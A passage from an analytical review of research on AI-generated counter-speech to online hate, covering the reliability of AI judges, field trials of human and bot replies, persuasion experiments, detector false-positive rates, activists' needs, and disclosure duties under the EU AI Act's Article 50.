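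A downward shift in the released labels would make weighted kappa too low but leave rank correlation about the same, which fits the results for coherence. It would not explain the low agreement on pairs, because it would not change which of two replies has the higher score. Because the scores span a narrow range, about half of the pairs are ties according to the labels. The experts never compared the replies directly, so a judge that detects a small but real difference between tied replies is counted as wrong.

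### More favourable results with GPT-4

Hengle and colleagues got the judge's scores to agree much more closely with human ratings using a method they call Auto-CSEval, which adjusts the judge's instructions. They start with 500 replies that experts have rated. A language model drafts step-by-step scoring instructions from a few of these, and the system keeps the drafts that produce scores correlating best with the experts'. It then gives the model the three replies on which its scores were furthest from the experts' and has it revise the instructions. The system repeats this process and chooses the best version.

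The table gives the average Spearman correlation with expert ratings across the four qualities.

| Judge | Plain instructions | Steps written by a model | Steps adjusted to expert ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Mistral | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

The choice of judge mattered more than the instructions. GPT-4 with plain instructions beat both open models with adjusted instructions. Adjusting the instructions raised GPT-4's score by only 0.05 over ordinary written steps and did not improve Mistral's. It may also have fitted the judge to the preferences of these five experts.

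These figures contradict the November study less than they seem to. They are rank correlations, and Alali and colleagues also got their better results with rank correlations. The judges also scored different kinds of replies, which evidently matters a lot. Hengle and colleagues tested judges on output from five models, ranging from a small DialoGPT to GPT-4, and bad replies from a weak model are easy to spot. Mistral with plain instructions reached 0.30 on suitableness in their study, while no model in the November study got above 0.05 on human-written replies.

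Alali and colleagues left out closed models because others could not reliably repeat the tests. That is reasonable, but it means the study did not test the models many researchers use as judges. The open models it covers date from late 2023 to early 2025, and GPT-4's lead in the table suggests that stronger judges could do considerably better. Neither study shows how well a current closed model would do, so anyone who wants to use one should first test it against people's ratings.

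### Ranking systems is easier than rating replies

The best-known result in favour of AI judges comes from ranking whole systems. Zubiaga and colleagues compared nine sets of replies, eight from four models with and without fine-tuning and one made up of the human-written references. They report that JudgeLM's ranking correlated with people's at 0.88, compared with 0.50 for BERTScore, the best similarity score.

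The published results don't fully support the correlation of 0.88. The table lists the human-written replies third in JudgeLM's ranking, but their score is the sixth highest. If the ranking follows the scores, JudgeLM placed these replies sixth, while people placed them second. The correlation would then be about 0.70, which is still better than BERTScore's.

A judge can rank systems well even if it is unreliable on single replies, because random errors tend to cancel out over many replies. Suppose every reply from system A deserves 3.5 and every reply from system B deserves 3.0, and the judge's score for each reply has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.5. When the judge compares one reply from each system, the difference between the two errors has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1. This is much larger than the real difference of 0.5, so the judge scores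 A higher only 59 percent of the time. With 100 replies from each system, the standard deviation of the average difference falls to 0.21, and the judge ranks A first 99 percent of the time.

Large differences between systems can also hide a judge's weakness. When Jones and colleagues used Vicuna as a judge, its overall scores correlated at 0.75 with people's across all three models, but at −0.12 among DialoGPT's replies alone. Vicuna's scores evidently reflected the chatbots' better writing, but they didn't separate DialoGPT's good replies from its bad ones. Asking Vicuna for separate scores on five qualities and averaging them raised the correlation on DialoGPT's replies to 0.37. GPT-4's single overall score reached 0.59 on the same replies.

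*CSEval* also reports high scores for ranking the models' replies, with all the judges between 0.86 and 0.90 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality with a maximum of 1. But even bad rankings score high on NDCG. If there are five replies, worth from five points for the best down to one for the worst, a random order scores 0.86 on average. Hengle and colleagues don't report a random baseline or explain how they assigned the points, so it is hard to know how much better than chance their judges were.

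Testing more replies doesn't correct a judge's consistent errors, so a system could still win because its replies share the judge's habits. Besides favouring length, JudgeLM gave higher scores to replies that cited specific research, though it couldn't tell whether the facts were true. It also scored refusals highly. The chat version of Llama 2 often replied with an apology and a refusal to help, yet JudgeLM ranked it much higher than people did. Jones and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 underrated Vicuna's replies, and suggest that it may favour text that resembles its own.

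Alali and colleagues suggest reducing human work by sending people the replies on which AI judges disagree. This would catch some doubtful cases, but on suitableness, their AI judges agreed strongly with one another and hardly at all with the experts. People would therefore also need to check a random sample of the replies on which the judges agree.

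## Do the replies change what people say or believe?

When people reply to hateful posts, a few more posters delete them, but there is only weak evidence that those posters share less hate afterwards. Trials of machine-written public replies have had conflicting results. In one trial, some hateful posts drew fewer likes after a bot replied. In another, replies tailored to each post had no clear benefit and may have done harm. There is stronger evidence that private conversations with a language model change people's stated beliefs, but it comes only from people who agreed to take part.

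### Replies written by people

Platforms promoted counter-speech before there was much evidence for it. In the literature review *Counterspeech*, Buerger (2024) notes that some platform executives have praised counter-speech as a way to reduce hate but given no basis for the claim. In *Online interventions for reducing hate speech and cyberhate*, a systematic review that mainly covered controlled studies up to the end of 2020, Windisch, Wiedlitzka and colleagues (2022) found 22 promising reports but could combine the results of only two studies. One of those tested hashtag campaigns such as #AkuTemanmu ("I am your friend") rather than replies to hateful posts.

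The two studies' combined effect was −0.134 standard deviations, a small reduction in hate. A standard deviation (SD) measures how much people typically differ, and researchers use it to compare effects measured on different scales. The published 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.321 to −0.054, which would rule out zero. But an interval centred on −0.134 should end near +0.054, so the last minus sign is probably a misprint. In any case, Windisch and colleagues conclude that the evidence is insufficient to tell whether such measures work.

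In *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech in a social media field experiment*, Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,350 English-speaking Twitter users who had posted xenophobic or racist messages to one of four groups. Users in three of the groups received a reply, which appealed to empathy in the first group, warned of consequences in the second and used humour in the third. The fourth group received no reply. The researchers measured whether users deleted the original message and how much xenophobic content they posted over the next four weeks. Empathy raised deletions by 0.2 SD and reduced later xenophobic posts by 0.1 SD. Humour and warnings had no consistent effect, although both are commonly listed as counter-speech strategies.

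Some of the same researchers then compared ways of evoking empathy. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) assigned the senders of 2,102 xenophobic tweets to receive one of four kinds of reply or none. The first asked senders to imagine being in the minority's position, and the second asked them to compare their tweet with attacks they had suffered online themselves. The third relayed the experience of someone from the minority, and the fourth only expressed disapproval.

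The three replies about perspective did about equally well. Together they raised the share of senders who deleted the tweet from 5.1 percent to 8.7 percent, a small effect of 0.14 standard deviations. After a disapproving reply, 6.6 percent deleted the tweet, too few to distinguish from the control group.

Later behaviour was harder to change. Over the next four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.6 percent of the control group's tweets and 0.3 percent of tweets by senders who had received a reply about perspective. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18, the probability of a difference at least this large if the replies had no effect).

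The senders' answers also suggest that few of them changed their minds. Gennaro and colleagues read 418 answers to the counter-speech and found that 13 were apologetic, 180 repeated the hatred or attacked the account that had replied, and 225 were neutral.

This trial also measured how many further likes the tweets received from bystanders. Tweets in the control group averaged 1.98, compared with 0.91 for tweets that received a reply about perspective. Gennaro and colleagues counted deleted tweets as receiving no likes, but the extra deletions would explain only about 0.07 of the difference if those tweets were of average popularity. The reply may therefore have discouraged other readers from liking the post. The evidence is not strong, because the p-value rises from 0.040 to 0.080 after correction for testing several outcomes.

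### What follows a reply in ordinary discussions

Trials can test only a few messages at a time. Lasser, Herderich and colleagues (2025), in *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions*, instead observed 130,127 discussions on German Twitter from 2015 to 2018, when refugees were a dominant political topic. They used classifiers to label more than a million tweets by argument, emotion and references to social groups. They then measured how much hate, toxicity and extreme speech followed, whoever wrote it. They looked at the next tweet by the person who had received the reply, the rest of the discussion, and all discussions from one day to the next.

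Plain opinions without insults, such as "Most people don't care what politics are pursued", were followed by the least hate on all three levels, even when they contained no facts. The classifiers put facts, honest questions and criticism of hypocrisy in a separate category of constructive comments. Sarcasm was also sometimes followed by better discussion, especially when organised extreme groups were active.

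This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reply but has no statistics to cite. It is weaker evidence about what replies cause, because people may offer mild opinions in discussions that are already calming down. Lasser and colleagues reduced this problem for individual replies by comparing tweets that answered similar messages in similar discussions, but matching accounts only for differences that they measured. The "opinion" label also describes a tweet's form, not which side it takes. A mild remark that agrees with a hateful post could be followed by little hate because it gives the author nothing to argue with.

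The same data show how hard it is to credit a particular campaign with reducing hate. Reconquista Internet, a citizens' group that organised replies to a far-right network, formed in April 2018, and hate fell briefly afterwards. But large street protests took place around the same time, and hate later began to rise again.

### A bot under live posts

The first trial of machine-written replies to live posts took place in Poland between August 24 and September 19, 2023. Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues built a Twitter bot that replied to hateful posts about Ukrainian refugees (*LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, 2023). Four times a day, a classifier searched recent tweets for such posts, and the system randomly assigned each one to receive a reply or no reply.

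GPT-4 wrote the replies, with a limit of 200 characters. For each tweet, its prompt contained the three most relevant of 23 vetted articles, selected by cosine similarity, and the same two examples of a hateful tweet with a good reply. Because the examples never changed, the trial can't show whether they helped.

People checked every draft before the bot posted it. They rejected 406 of the 1,282 drafts. They rejected 238 of these because the original tweet wasn't hateful, although the classifier had produced no false positives in its offline test. The final comparison was between 753 tweets that received a reply and 729 that did not.

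The outcome was approval by bystanders, which Podolak and colleagues measured as

engagement = new likes / new views

over at least six days. For original tweets that gained ten or more views, this fell from 3.5 likes per hundred views to 2.7, a reduction of 23 percent. The other three comparisons found no significant change. Engagement was 8 percent lower for original tweets with at least 100 new views. For tweets that were themselves replies, it was 8 percent higher with at least 10 new views and 16 percent lower with at least 100.

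The 23 percent reduction had a p-value of 0.027, which a simple correction for four comparisons would raise to about 0.11. The two groups may also have differed in ways other than the reply, because reviewers dropped tweets from the bot's group if the draft was off-topic or poor, and they apparently had no drafts to judge for the control group.

Other users also replied more often, from 0.32 to 0.81 replies per hundred views on original tweets with ten or more new views, not counting the bot's own. Podolak and colleagues suggest that people are more willing to speak once someone else has, but they did not record whether the new replies opposed the hatred, supported it or attacked the bot. Bot replies that linked to an article drew 24 percent more responses than those without a link, and the extra responses may have been arguments, but the links made no difference to how many likes the hateful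 tweet received.

### What bystanders do next

In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at bystanders. They recruited 52 people aged 18 to 27 who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. On a simulated version of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, each participant read eight hateful posts and a reply to each from an account labelled as a platform bot. GPT-5 generated the replies from a few-shot prompt with eight fixed demonstrations. The researchers checked the replies and regenerated any that did not follow the intended strategy.

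Participants rated the replies 3.33 out of 5 for credibility but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Participants' confidence about answering hate speech and their willingness to join in rose slightly. Wang and colleagues asked the same questions before and after each reply and had no comparison group that saw no reply, so some of the rise may come from answering the questions twice.

Interview participants reacted differently to the bot's replies. Some said a good reply gave them an argument to build on, while others felt that the bot had dealt with the matter and they could just press "like". A poor reply discouraged one participant, who reasoned that the AI knew more about the subject and had still failed, but it provoked another into writing a better one. A trial that counted only human replies could therefore find no change on average, even if some bystanders spoke up and others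 fell silent.

Replies that appealed to reason scored higher for quality and acceptance than those that appealed to emotion, but the strategy made no significant difference to willingness to act. Several participants found expressions of solidarity from a bot hollow. "If a real person says it, I believe they mean it", one said. This is a problem for bots because, among replies written by people, supportive and empathic ones get the best results.

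### Tailored replies to people who post hate

The main advantage of a language model seems to be that it can tailor a reply to what a post says, which a generic message can't do. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested tailored replies on 2,664 people who had posted hateful content on X (formerly Twitter) in June and July 2024. They randomly assigned these people to five groups. In two groups, each person received one of several fixed messages, which appealed to empathy in one group and warned of consequences in the other. In two more groups, people received an empathic reply or a warning that Llama 3 70B had written for their post. The fifth group received nothing.

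The replies came from human-run accounts with neutral profiles, and recipients learned about the experiment only after it ended. Bär and colleagues measured three outcomes, all concerning the person who wrote the hateful post. They checked after two weeks whether the original post was gone, counted hateful posts among up to 100 of that person's recent ones, and used Perspective API to compare the toxicity of the person's posts before and after the reply.

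| Reply | Deleted the post | Later hateful posts | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1% | 9.07 | +3.4% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.9% | 9.20 | +3.0% |
| Tailored, empathy | 3.7% | 8.18 | +9.7% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.7% | 8.04 | +1.9% |
| Tailored, warning | 5.2% | 9.16 | +4.5% |

Bär and colleagues then adjusted for users' earlier behaviour and other characteristics. The fixed warning reduced later hateful posts by about one per person (p = 0.022). People who received a tailored empathic reply were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post than people who received no reply (p = 0.035). Tailored warnings were followed by 0.84 more hateful posts than fixed warnings, and toxicity rose more after tailored empathic replies than after fixed ones.

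"Backfire" is a strong word for these results. Neither kind of tailored reply was followed by significantly more hateful posts or toxicity than no reply, so the clearest sign of harm is the drop in deletions. The analysis also made 18 main comparisons: four kinds of reply against the control group and two tailored kinds against fixed ones, each on three outcomes. At the usual 5 percent level, about one of these would be expected to be significant by chance. Four were, but all had p-values between 0.02 and 0.05, and none would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The trial gives no reason to think that tailoring helps, and it raises some concern that tailoring does harm.

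It also can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of authorship, because people wrote all the fixed messages and a model wrote all the tailored ones. Adding two groups, one with fixed messages written by a model and one with tailored replies written by people, would show whether tailoring or authorship made the difference.

### Persuasive in whose eyes?

*Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict that result, but its title refers to perceived persuasiveness. Nearly 4,800 crowd workers judged how likely a reply was to make the toxic commenter more civil and to steer the conversation back to civility. The workers had not written the toxic comments or taken part in the discussions, and nobody posted the replies.

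Cima and colleagues used Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, to answer 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. The toxicity was mostly obscenity and insults, so the comments were not necessarily hate speech. They generated replies in 36 ways, varying the model's input and fine-tuning data, and had people rate seven of the 36.

Adding earlier messages from the thread and ten of the author's past comments improved the replies' ratings for persuading the author. Adding the thread alone produced a significant gain only when raters could also see the context. Four other versions, all fine-tuned, did worse than the baseline on nearly everything except sounding human, and the fine-tuning seems to have been the cause. One of them received the same context as the best version, but 91 percent of its replies did not address the author's behaviour, and 9 percent were toxic themselves. Its replies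 averaged 17 tokens, against 74 for the best version.

Automatic scores combined measures such as variety, readability and similarity to the author's own language. They ranked the fine-tuned version among the best, although it often did not oppose the comment, and ranked the systems people preferred among the worst. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation on the same scale as Spearman's, was −0.05 between the automatic ranking and the ranking by raters who saw no context, and −0.43 for raters who saw it. The two groups of raters agreed much more with each other, with a tau of 0.62.

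### What could reconcile the results

Part of the conflict arises because the two studies use "contextualized" differently. Bär and colleagues use it for a reply that takes account of the hateful post, rather than a fixed message. In the study by Cima and colleagues, the model always received the toxic comment, even in the "generic" baseline, and context meant the thread and the commenter's history. The better-rated replies therefore beat replies close to what Bär and colleagues call contextualized. Neither study shows how replies that use the commenter's history compare with a fixed warning on a live platform.

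The studies also measure effects on different people. A reply can make a hateful post less popular with readers while annoying its author, so the Polish results and those of Bär and colleagues could both be right. Likewise, crowd workers can find a message persuasive even if its recipient would resent it, especially if it refers to things the recipient wrote elsewhere.

The results for empathy are harder to reconcile, because two trials measured the same behaviour by the same kind of person and found opposite effects. Deletions rose from 5.1 to 8.7 percent in the trial by Gennaro and colleagues, but fell from 7.1 to under 4 percent in the trial by Bär and colleagues. Machine authorship can't fully explain the difference, because the fixed empathic messages, written by people and modelled on those used by Hangartner and colleagues, did about as badly as the tailored ones.

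Bär and colleagues suggest that Twitter had changed. It reportedly became more hostile after its sale in 2022, and users may have come to expect fewer consequences for hateful posts. That could explain why counter-speech stopped working, but it doesn't so easily explain why an appeal to empathy would make people keep their posts up. The wording may also matter. Gennaro and colleagues had their best results when they reminded senders of their own experience of attacks, which is more specific than asking them to consider other people's feelings, though the margin was small and statistically uncertain.

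Another possibility is that recipients of tailored replies recognised a machine's style and felt deceived. Bär and colleagues consider this plausible but did not ask the recipients. Podolak and colleagues labelled their account as a bot and still saw fewer likes, though bystanders may mind a bot less than the person it is correcting does.

The two trials on live posts used GPT-4 and Llama 3, which are both old now, so newer models might write better replies. But Bär and colleagues tried both and saw no difference in quality, and awkward writing wasn't the obvious weakness of the replies in any of these studies.

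The differences between trials could also be partly luck.

### Why good trials are rare

Small effects need large groups. For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Detecting 0.2 SD requires 16 / 0.04 = 400 people per group. Detecting 0.1 SD, the reduction in later posts that Hangartner and colleagues reported, requires 16 / 0.01 = 1,600 per group.

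None of the four field trials had groups that large. For each trial, the table shows the smallest effect that a simple comparison of two groups would usually detect, calculated by dividing the trial's total equally among its groups and rearranging the formula.

| Trial | Whose behaviour | Outcomes | Average group | Smallest effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Author | Deletion, later posts | 338 | 0.22 SD |
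| Gennaro and colleagues | Author and bystanders | Deletion, later posts, likes | 420 | 0.20 SD |
| Podolak and colleagues | Bystanders | Likes per view | 741 | 0.15 SD |
| Bär and colleagues | Author | Deletion, later posts, toxicity | 533 | 0.17 SD |

Low statistical power could explain the mostly null results from Bär and colleagues. They think this is unlikely because their sample was larger than those of earlier studies, but they split it into five groups. In their control group, 0.1 SD corresponds to a difference of about 2.6 percentage points in deletion. That difference would matter to a platform, but a comparison between groups of 533 would usually fail to detect it. Trials of this size also tend to exaggerate the effects they find, since only an unusually large difference reaches significance. The results from Hangartner and colleagues may be exaggerated for the same reason.

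Researchers can study fewer people if they adjust for past behaviour. If the correlation between what people posted before and after the reply is ρ, the required number is multiplied by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, the 1,600 people per group become about 820. The adjustment helps when the study measures later posts, since people who have posted a lot of hate will probably continue. It helps less when the study measures deletion, because it is hard to predict from an author's earlier posts whether they will remove this one.

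Researchers can also combine similar groups, as Gennaro and colleagues did with their three replies about perspective. Combining groups makes a small effect easier to find, but researchers can then no longer tell which reply produced it.

Recruiting is slow. Bär and colleagues checked every post by hand, partly to satisfy their ethics board, treated each person only once, and excluded likely bots and inactive accounts. They enrolled 2,778 people over seven weeks, recruiting only on weekdays. At that pace, enrolling five groups of 1,600 would take almost five months, during which the platform, the news and the model could all change. The experiment also requires access to the platform's data and involves replying to people who haven't agreed to take part. Rating studies avoid most of these difficulties, which helps explain why they are much more common.

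### Private conversations with a model

Trials with volunteers are easier to run and have more encouraging results. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports a 2025 trial supported by the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. The 1,224 participants were American adults who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories. They described their belief and their evidence for it, and rated how confident they were. One group then discussed the belief with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to debunk it. A second group talked to the model about working from home. The third only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory, with no arguments against it.

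The outcomes were stated confidence in the theory and stated favourability towards Jews. Compared with the two control groups, the debunking conversation substantially reduced belief. It also made participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews more favourable. The third group, which received only a label, is especially relevant to counter-speech because a bare label is much like a short public denunciation. Specific counter-evidence did better than the label, which supports using facts when someone holds a definite false belief and is willing to discuss it.

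Facts had less effect on attitudes towards refugees. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,358 people in Britain and Kenya, using OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 20b. The model corrected misconceptions in one kind of conversation, interviewed participants about their own values in another, and encouraged empathy in a third. In a fourth, participants played a refugee through six scenes, such as leaving home or reaching a border. A control group chatted about cats and dogs. The table shows the change in stated support for refugees relative to that group, in points out of 100. The last column comes from a separate British experiment with a follow-up survey after two weeks.

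| Conversation | Britain | Kenya | Britain, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misconceptions | 1.1 | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Interview about values | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 |
| Empathy | 3.6 | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| Roleplay | 9.7 | 12.6 | 5.9 |

All the immediate effects were statistically significant except the effect of correcting misconceptions in Britain. None was significant after two weeks. Roleplay also raised support for refugee-friendly policies by 9.6 points at the two-week follow-up, but this narrowly missed significance too (p = 0.070). Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that confirming an effect of that size, 0.31 SD, would require about 200 people per group, roughly twice as many as they had. Participants became more willing to help refugees, but their general perceptions of refugees, such as whether refugees seem warm or trustworthy, did not change in any of the experiments.

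The two sets of results are compatible if a reply's effect depends on the belief or attitude it targets. Evidence can contradict the claims in a conspiracy theory, but reluctance to support refugees may rest on fear or on a sense of who deserves help.

These effects, like those in the earlier experiments on conspiracy beliefs, may not carry over to replies under hateful posts. Roleplay took twelve exchanges with a willing participant, while someone who posts hate gets one unrequested message and can ignore it or block the account. The British samples leaned slightly left on average, and even the believers in the ADL trial had only endorsed a theory in a survey, which is different from attacking anyone.

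Slider ratings are also easier to change than online behavior. A participant who has just spent ten minutes with a model that defends refugees may guess what the researchers hope to hear, and moving a slider takes less effort than deleting a post or writing differently for the next month.

Privacy may make the biggest difference. In a private chat, someone can concede a point without anyone else knowing, but whoever wrote the post about the Syrian families would have to back down in front of those families and the neighbours who agreed with it.

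## Who should write, check and send the replies?

Public replies are safest when a model drafts them and a person checks and sends them. A platform can warn posters privately with less checking, because fewer people see a mistake. A bot that replies in public without review needs an extremely accurate detector, or most of its replies may go to people who posted nothing hateful. Faster drafting may not lead many more people to take part in counter-speech, since those who stay silent mostly give reasons other than lack of time.

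The three arrangements differ in who bears the cost of a mistake.

| Arrangement | If the post was harmless | If the reply is false or offensive | Who can stop the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model drafts, a person edits and sends | The sender discards the draft, or accuses someone unfairly under their own name | The sender takes the blame and the backlash | The sender |
| A platform warns the poster before publication | The poster reads an undeserved warning and may abandon the post | Only the poster sees it | The poster, by ignoring it |
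| A bot replies in public | The poster faces an accusation in front of other readers | The poster, the people under attack and bystanders all see it | Nobody, until it is online |

The bot's operator suffers least from an error and so has the weakest reason to be careful. A human sender has more to lose, but their check is only useful if they read the draft carefully. The experts in the study by Martone and colleagues changed about 60 percent of their drafts, but a tired volunteer with a hundred to approve might change far fewer.

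A mistaken private warning does little harm as long as the poster can still publish. But a warning offers nothing to the people under attack. If the person who wrote the post about the Syrian families ignores it, the post appears without a reply. None of the field trials tested such warnings, so the argument for them rests on how little harm a mistaken one does.

### How many replies would go to harmless posts?

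Suppose 1 percent of posts are hateful, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. These are the results for 10,000 posts:

| | Hateful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

If a bot answers every flagged post, 495 of its 585 replies, or 85 percent, go to harmless posts. In general, if h is the share of posts that are hateful, r the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless posts that it wrongly flags, then

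share of replies to harmless posts = f(1 − h) / (f(1 − h) + r·h)

Catching more hate hardly reduces the share of misdirected replies, which would still be 83 percent with r at 100 percent. Reducing false alarms helps a lot. The share falls to 52 percent with f at 1 percent, and to 10 percent with f at 0.1 percent. Using the bot only where hate is common also helps. In a discussion where a fifth of the posts are hateful, the original detector would misdirect 18 percent of its replies.

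The usual tests can hide this problem. On a test set where half the posts are hateful, only about 5 percent of the same detector's flags would be wrong. Similarly, in the Polish trial by Podolak and colleagues, a classifier that had looked faultless offline flagged many harmless tweets.

Classifiers such as Perspective also tend to wrongly flag African-American English and counter-speech more often than other text, so a bot might rebuke someone who quoted an insult to object to it.

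Human review prevents most of these errors, but it uses up some of the time automation was supposed to save. With the original figures, a reviewer reads six and a half drafts for every one that answers a hateful post. If each draft takes a minute to judge, that is six and a half minutes per useful reply. The charity writers in *CONAN* needed about eight minutes to write a reply, although they did not have to look for the hateful posts.

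### Is the shortage of writers the main obstacle?

Work on automatic generation is usually motivated by the burden of writing replies by hand. For *Counterspeakers' Perspectives*, Mun, Buerger and colleagues (2024) asked people what holds them back from replying. They interviewed ten activists in six countries who had answered hate for two to ten years, and surveyed 342 social media users through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Nearly all the survey participants lived in the United States, and 83 percent were white.

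Of the 330 participants who had seen hate speech online, 73 percent said they had stayed silent because they thought a reply would have no impact, and 31 percent because they feared anger, hateful messages or threats. Only 22 percent said they hadn't known what to say, 21 percent that they had no time, and 17 percent that they hadn't known how to phrase it. They could choose several reasons.

A drafting tool deals directly with the last three reasons. It does nothing about threats, and it helps with the first reason only if its replies work better than the ones people would write themselves. The field trials give little support for that. The survey isn't conclusive, because people may not know why they stayed silent, and "it wouldn't have helped" is a more comfortable answer than "I couldn't be bothered". But it gives reason to doubt that many more people would reply if writing were quicker.

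Time matters more for experienced activists, but writing takes up only part of it. One interviewee said that writing a sensible reply "takes me forever". Another spent up to two hours looking for discussions worth joining. If someone searches for two hours and then writes one reply in eight minutes, a tool that produced the reply instantly would save about 6 percent of the total time.

Another way to get more replies is to organise people to write them, as the #iamhere movement does. The journalist Mina Dennert started it as a Facebook group in Sweden in 2016, and by 2021 it had over 150,000 members in groups around the world. Moderators find hate or misinformation in the comments under news articles and point members to it. Members write respectful comments in their own words, add the group's hashtag so that others can find them, and support one another's comments. They write mainly for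 people reading the discussion, and the movement encourages them not to engage with trolls.

This organisation deals with several of the obstacles in the survey. Moderators do the searching, support from other members makes a comment more visible, and nobody has to face the backlash alone. Taking part is still dangerous, since opponents have threatened members and published their personal details. Even a movement of this size can answer only a small fraction of online hate, so anyone who hopes to answer all of it will have too few writers. A group that picks its discussions may benefit more from help with finding them and coping with the reaction than from help with the wording.

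### What did people want from AI?

The activists Mun and colleagues interviewed mostly wanted help with preparation. Some were interested in a tool that finds hate speech but wanted full control of everything after that. Survey participants were more open to automation. Some wanted an AI to reply anonymously on their behalf or to deal with the hostile messages that followed. Facts were the most popular form of help. 66 percent liked the idea of a bot that posts relevant facts, and 58 percent thought a tool that suggests facts to the writer would be useful.

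People also doubted that a model would understand their situation. An interviewee in Cameroon pointed out that hate speech there differs from hate speech in the United States, and that models learn mainly from Western data.

In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with five British organisations that work on violence against women and other gender-based violence, among them Glitch, which focuses on abuse of Black women online, and a group of young survivors at the Compass Centre, a small rural charity. Participants looked at real hateful posts and discussed how to respond.

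Before deciding what to write, participants wanted to know how old the post was, how many people had seen and shared it, how many followers its author had, and whether the author knew the target. A reply to an old post can draw new attention to it. Participants from two of the groups would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following, but a kinder tone with a young person at risk of radicalisation. Some organisations forbid their staff to engage with perpetrators at all, so they could not use a tool that always writes to the author.

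The usual datasets leave out most of this information. Dinkar and colleagues reviewed 74 studies and found that almost half reused existing data, while about 43 percent did not identify the group the hate targeted. In 26 of the studies, the researchers themselves or other academics annotated or evaluated the replies. A few examples from such data can't show a model when not to reply, because every post in them comes with a reply.

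The five organisations all work on gender-based violence, and other organisations may have different priorities. But the missing information is mostly easy to collect. A tool could show a post's date, views and shares next to the draft and let the user decide.

### Should readers know that a machine wrote the reply?

The young survivors at the Compass Centre agreed unanimously that automated replies should be disclosed as automated. The case for disclosure is practical as well as moral. An activist told Mun and colleagues that an automated reply "loses all credibility" once people work out that it came from a bot, so hiding its source could damage the whole campaign's reputation.

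The argument against labelling bots is that a label gives readers an easy reason to dismiss the reply. Some participants in the study by Wang and colleagues did find a bot's expressions of solidarity hollow, but that seems a better reason to stop bots from expressing solidarity than to hide that they are bots.

Disclosure is harder to define when a person and a model write together. Readers would learn very little from a label on every reply that had help with its grammar. It may be more useful to require that the sender mean what the reply says and accept responsibility for it. A human sender can truthfully write "I vote the same way you do", or delete the line if it is false. But drafting tools can weaken that sense of responsibility. One survey participant liked the "plausible deniability", because they could blame the AI if a reply caused trouble. Another refused to use a tool because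 standing up to hate was too important to their morality to hand over.

The strongest disagreement is about posting a high volume of replies, which a bot could do in seconds. Swedish members of #iamhere say that their comments change the balance of a discussion, so that readers are less likely to think the hateful view is the common one. Dinkar and colleagues suggest that when a crowd attacks one person, the number of replies may matter more than their quality.

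If one bot posts a hundred supportive comments, they don't show that a hundred people cared enough to write them. The research organisation GovAI warns in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that people could mistake even synthetic likes and shares for genuine opinion. People who post hate can also run bots, and one survey participant expected the two sides' tools to argue "back and forth indefinitely". Each reply may also lead the platform's algorithm to show the original post to more people. A campaign could avoid much of this by limiting its bot to one labelled reply per discussion.

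### What does EU law require?

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which began to apply on August 2, 2026, requires that people be told when they are dealing with a bot. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, deferred only certain obligations, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how it reads the law, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The consequences differ for the three arrangements:

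- **A public bot** has to make clear that it is an AI no later than its first interaction with each person. The guidelines name social media bots as an example. A notice in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is a vague word such as "assistant". AI agents must also disclose on whose behalf they act.
- **A person who properly reviews and sends a draft** does not trigger this duty. The mere possibility that someone could step in doesn't count as review.
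- **A private warning from a platform** is a less clear case, which the guidelines don't discuss. The duty covers systems that can exchange information with a person in both directions. A fixed notice might fall outside it, while a system that comments on each new version of the post probably would not. Labelling both would be the safe choice.

A separate labelling duty covers AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A public reply that gives facts about refugees could well qualify, while "Please be kind" probably wouldn't. The text needs no label if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The review must include fact-checking, not just grammar correction. A charity can post without a label if its staff check each reply this way, it takes editorial responsibility, and its contact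 details are easy to find. Individuals who reply in a purely personal capacity are exempt.

Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, with some exceptions for light editing. Systems on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to comply. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or, for companies, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

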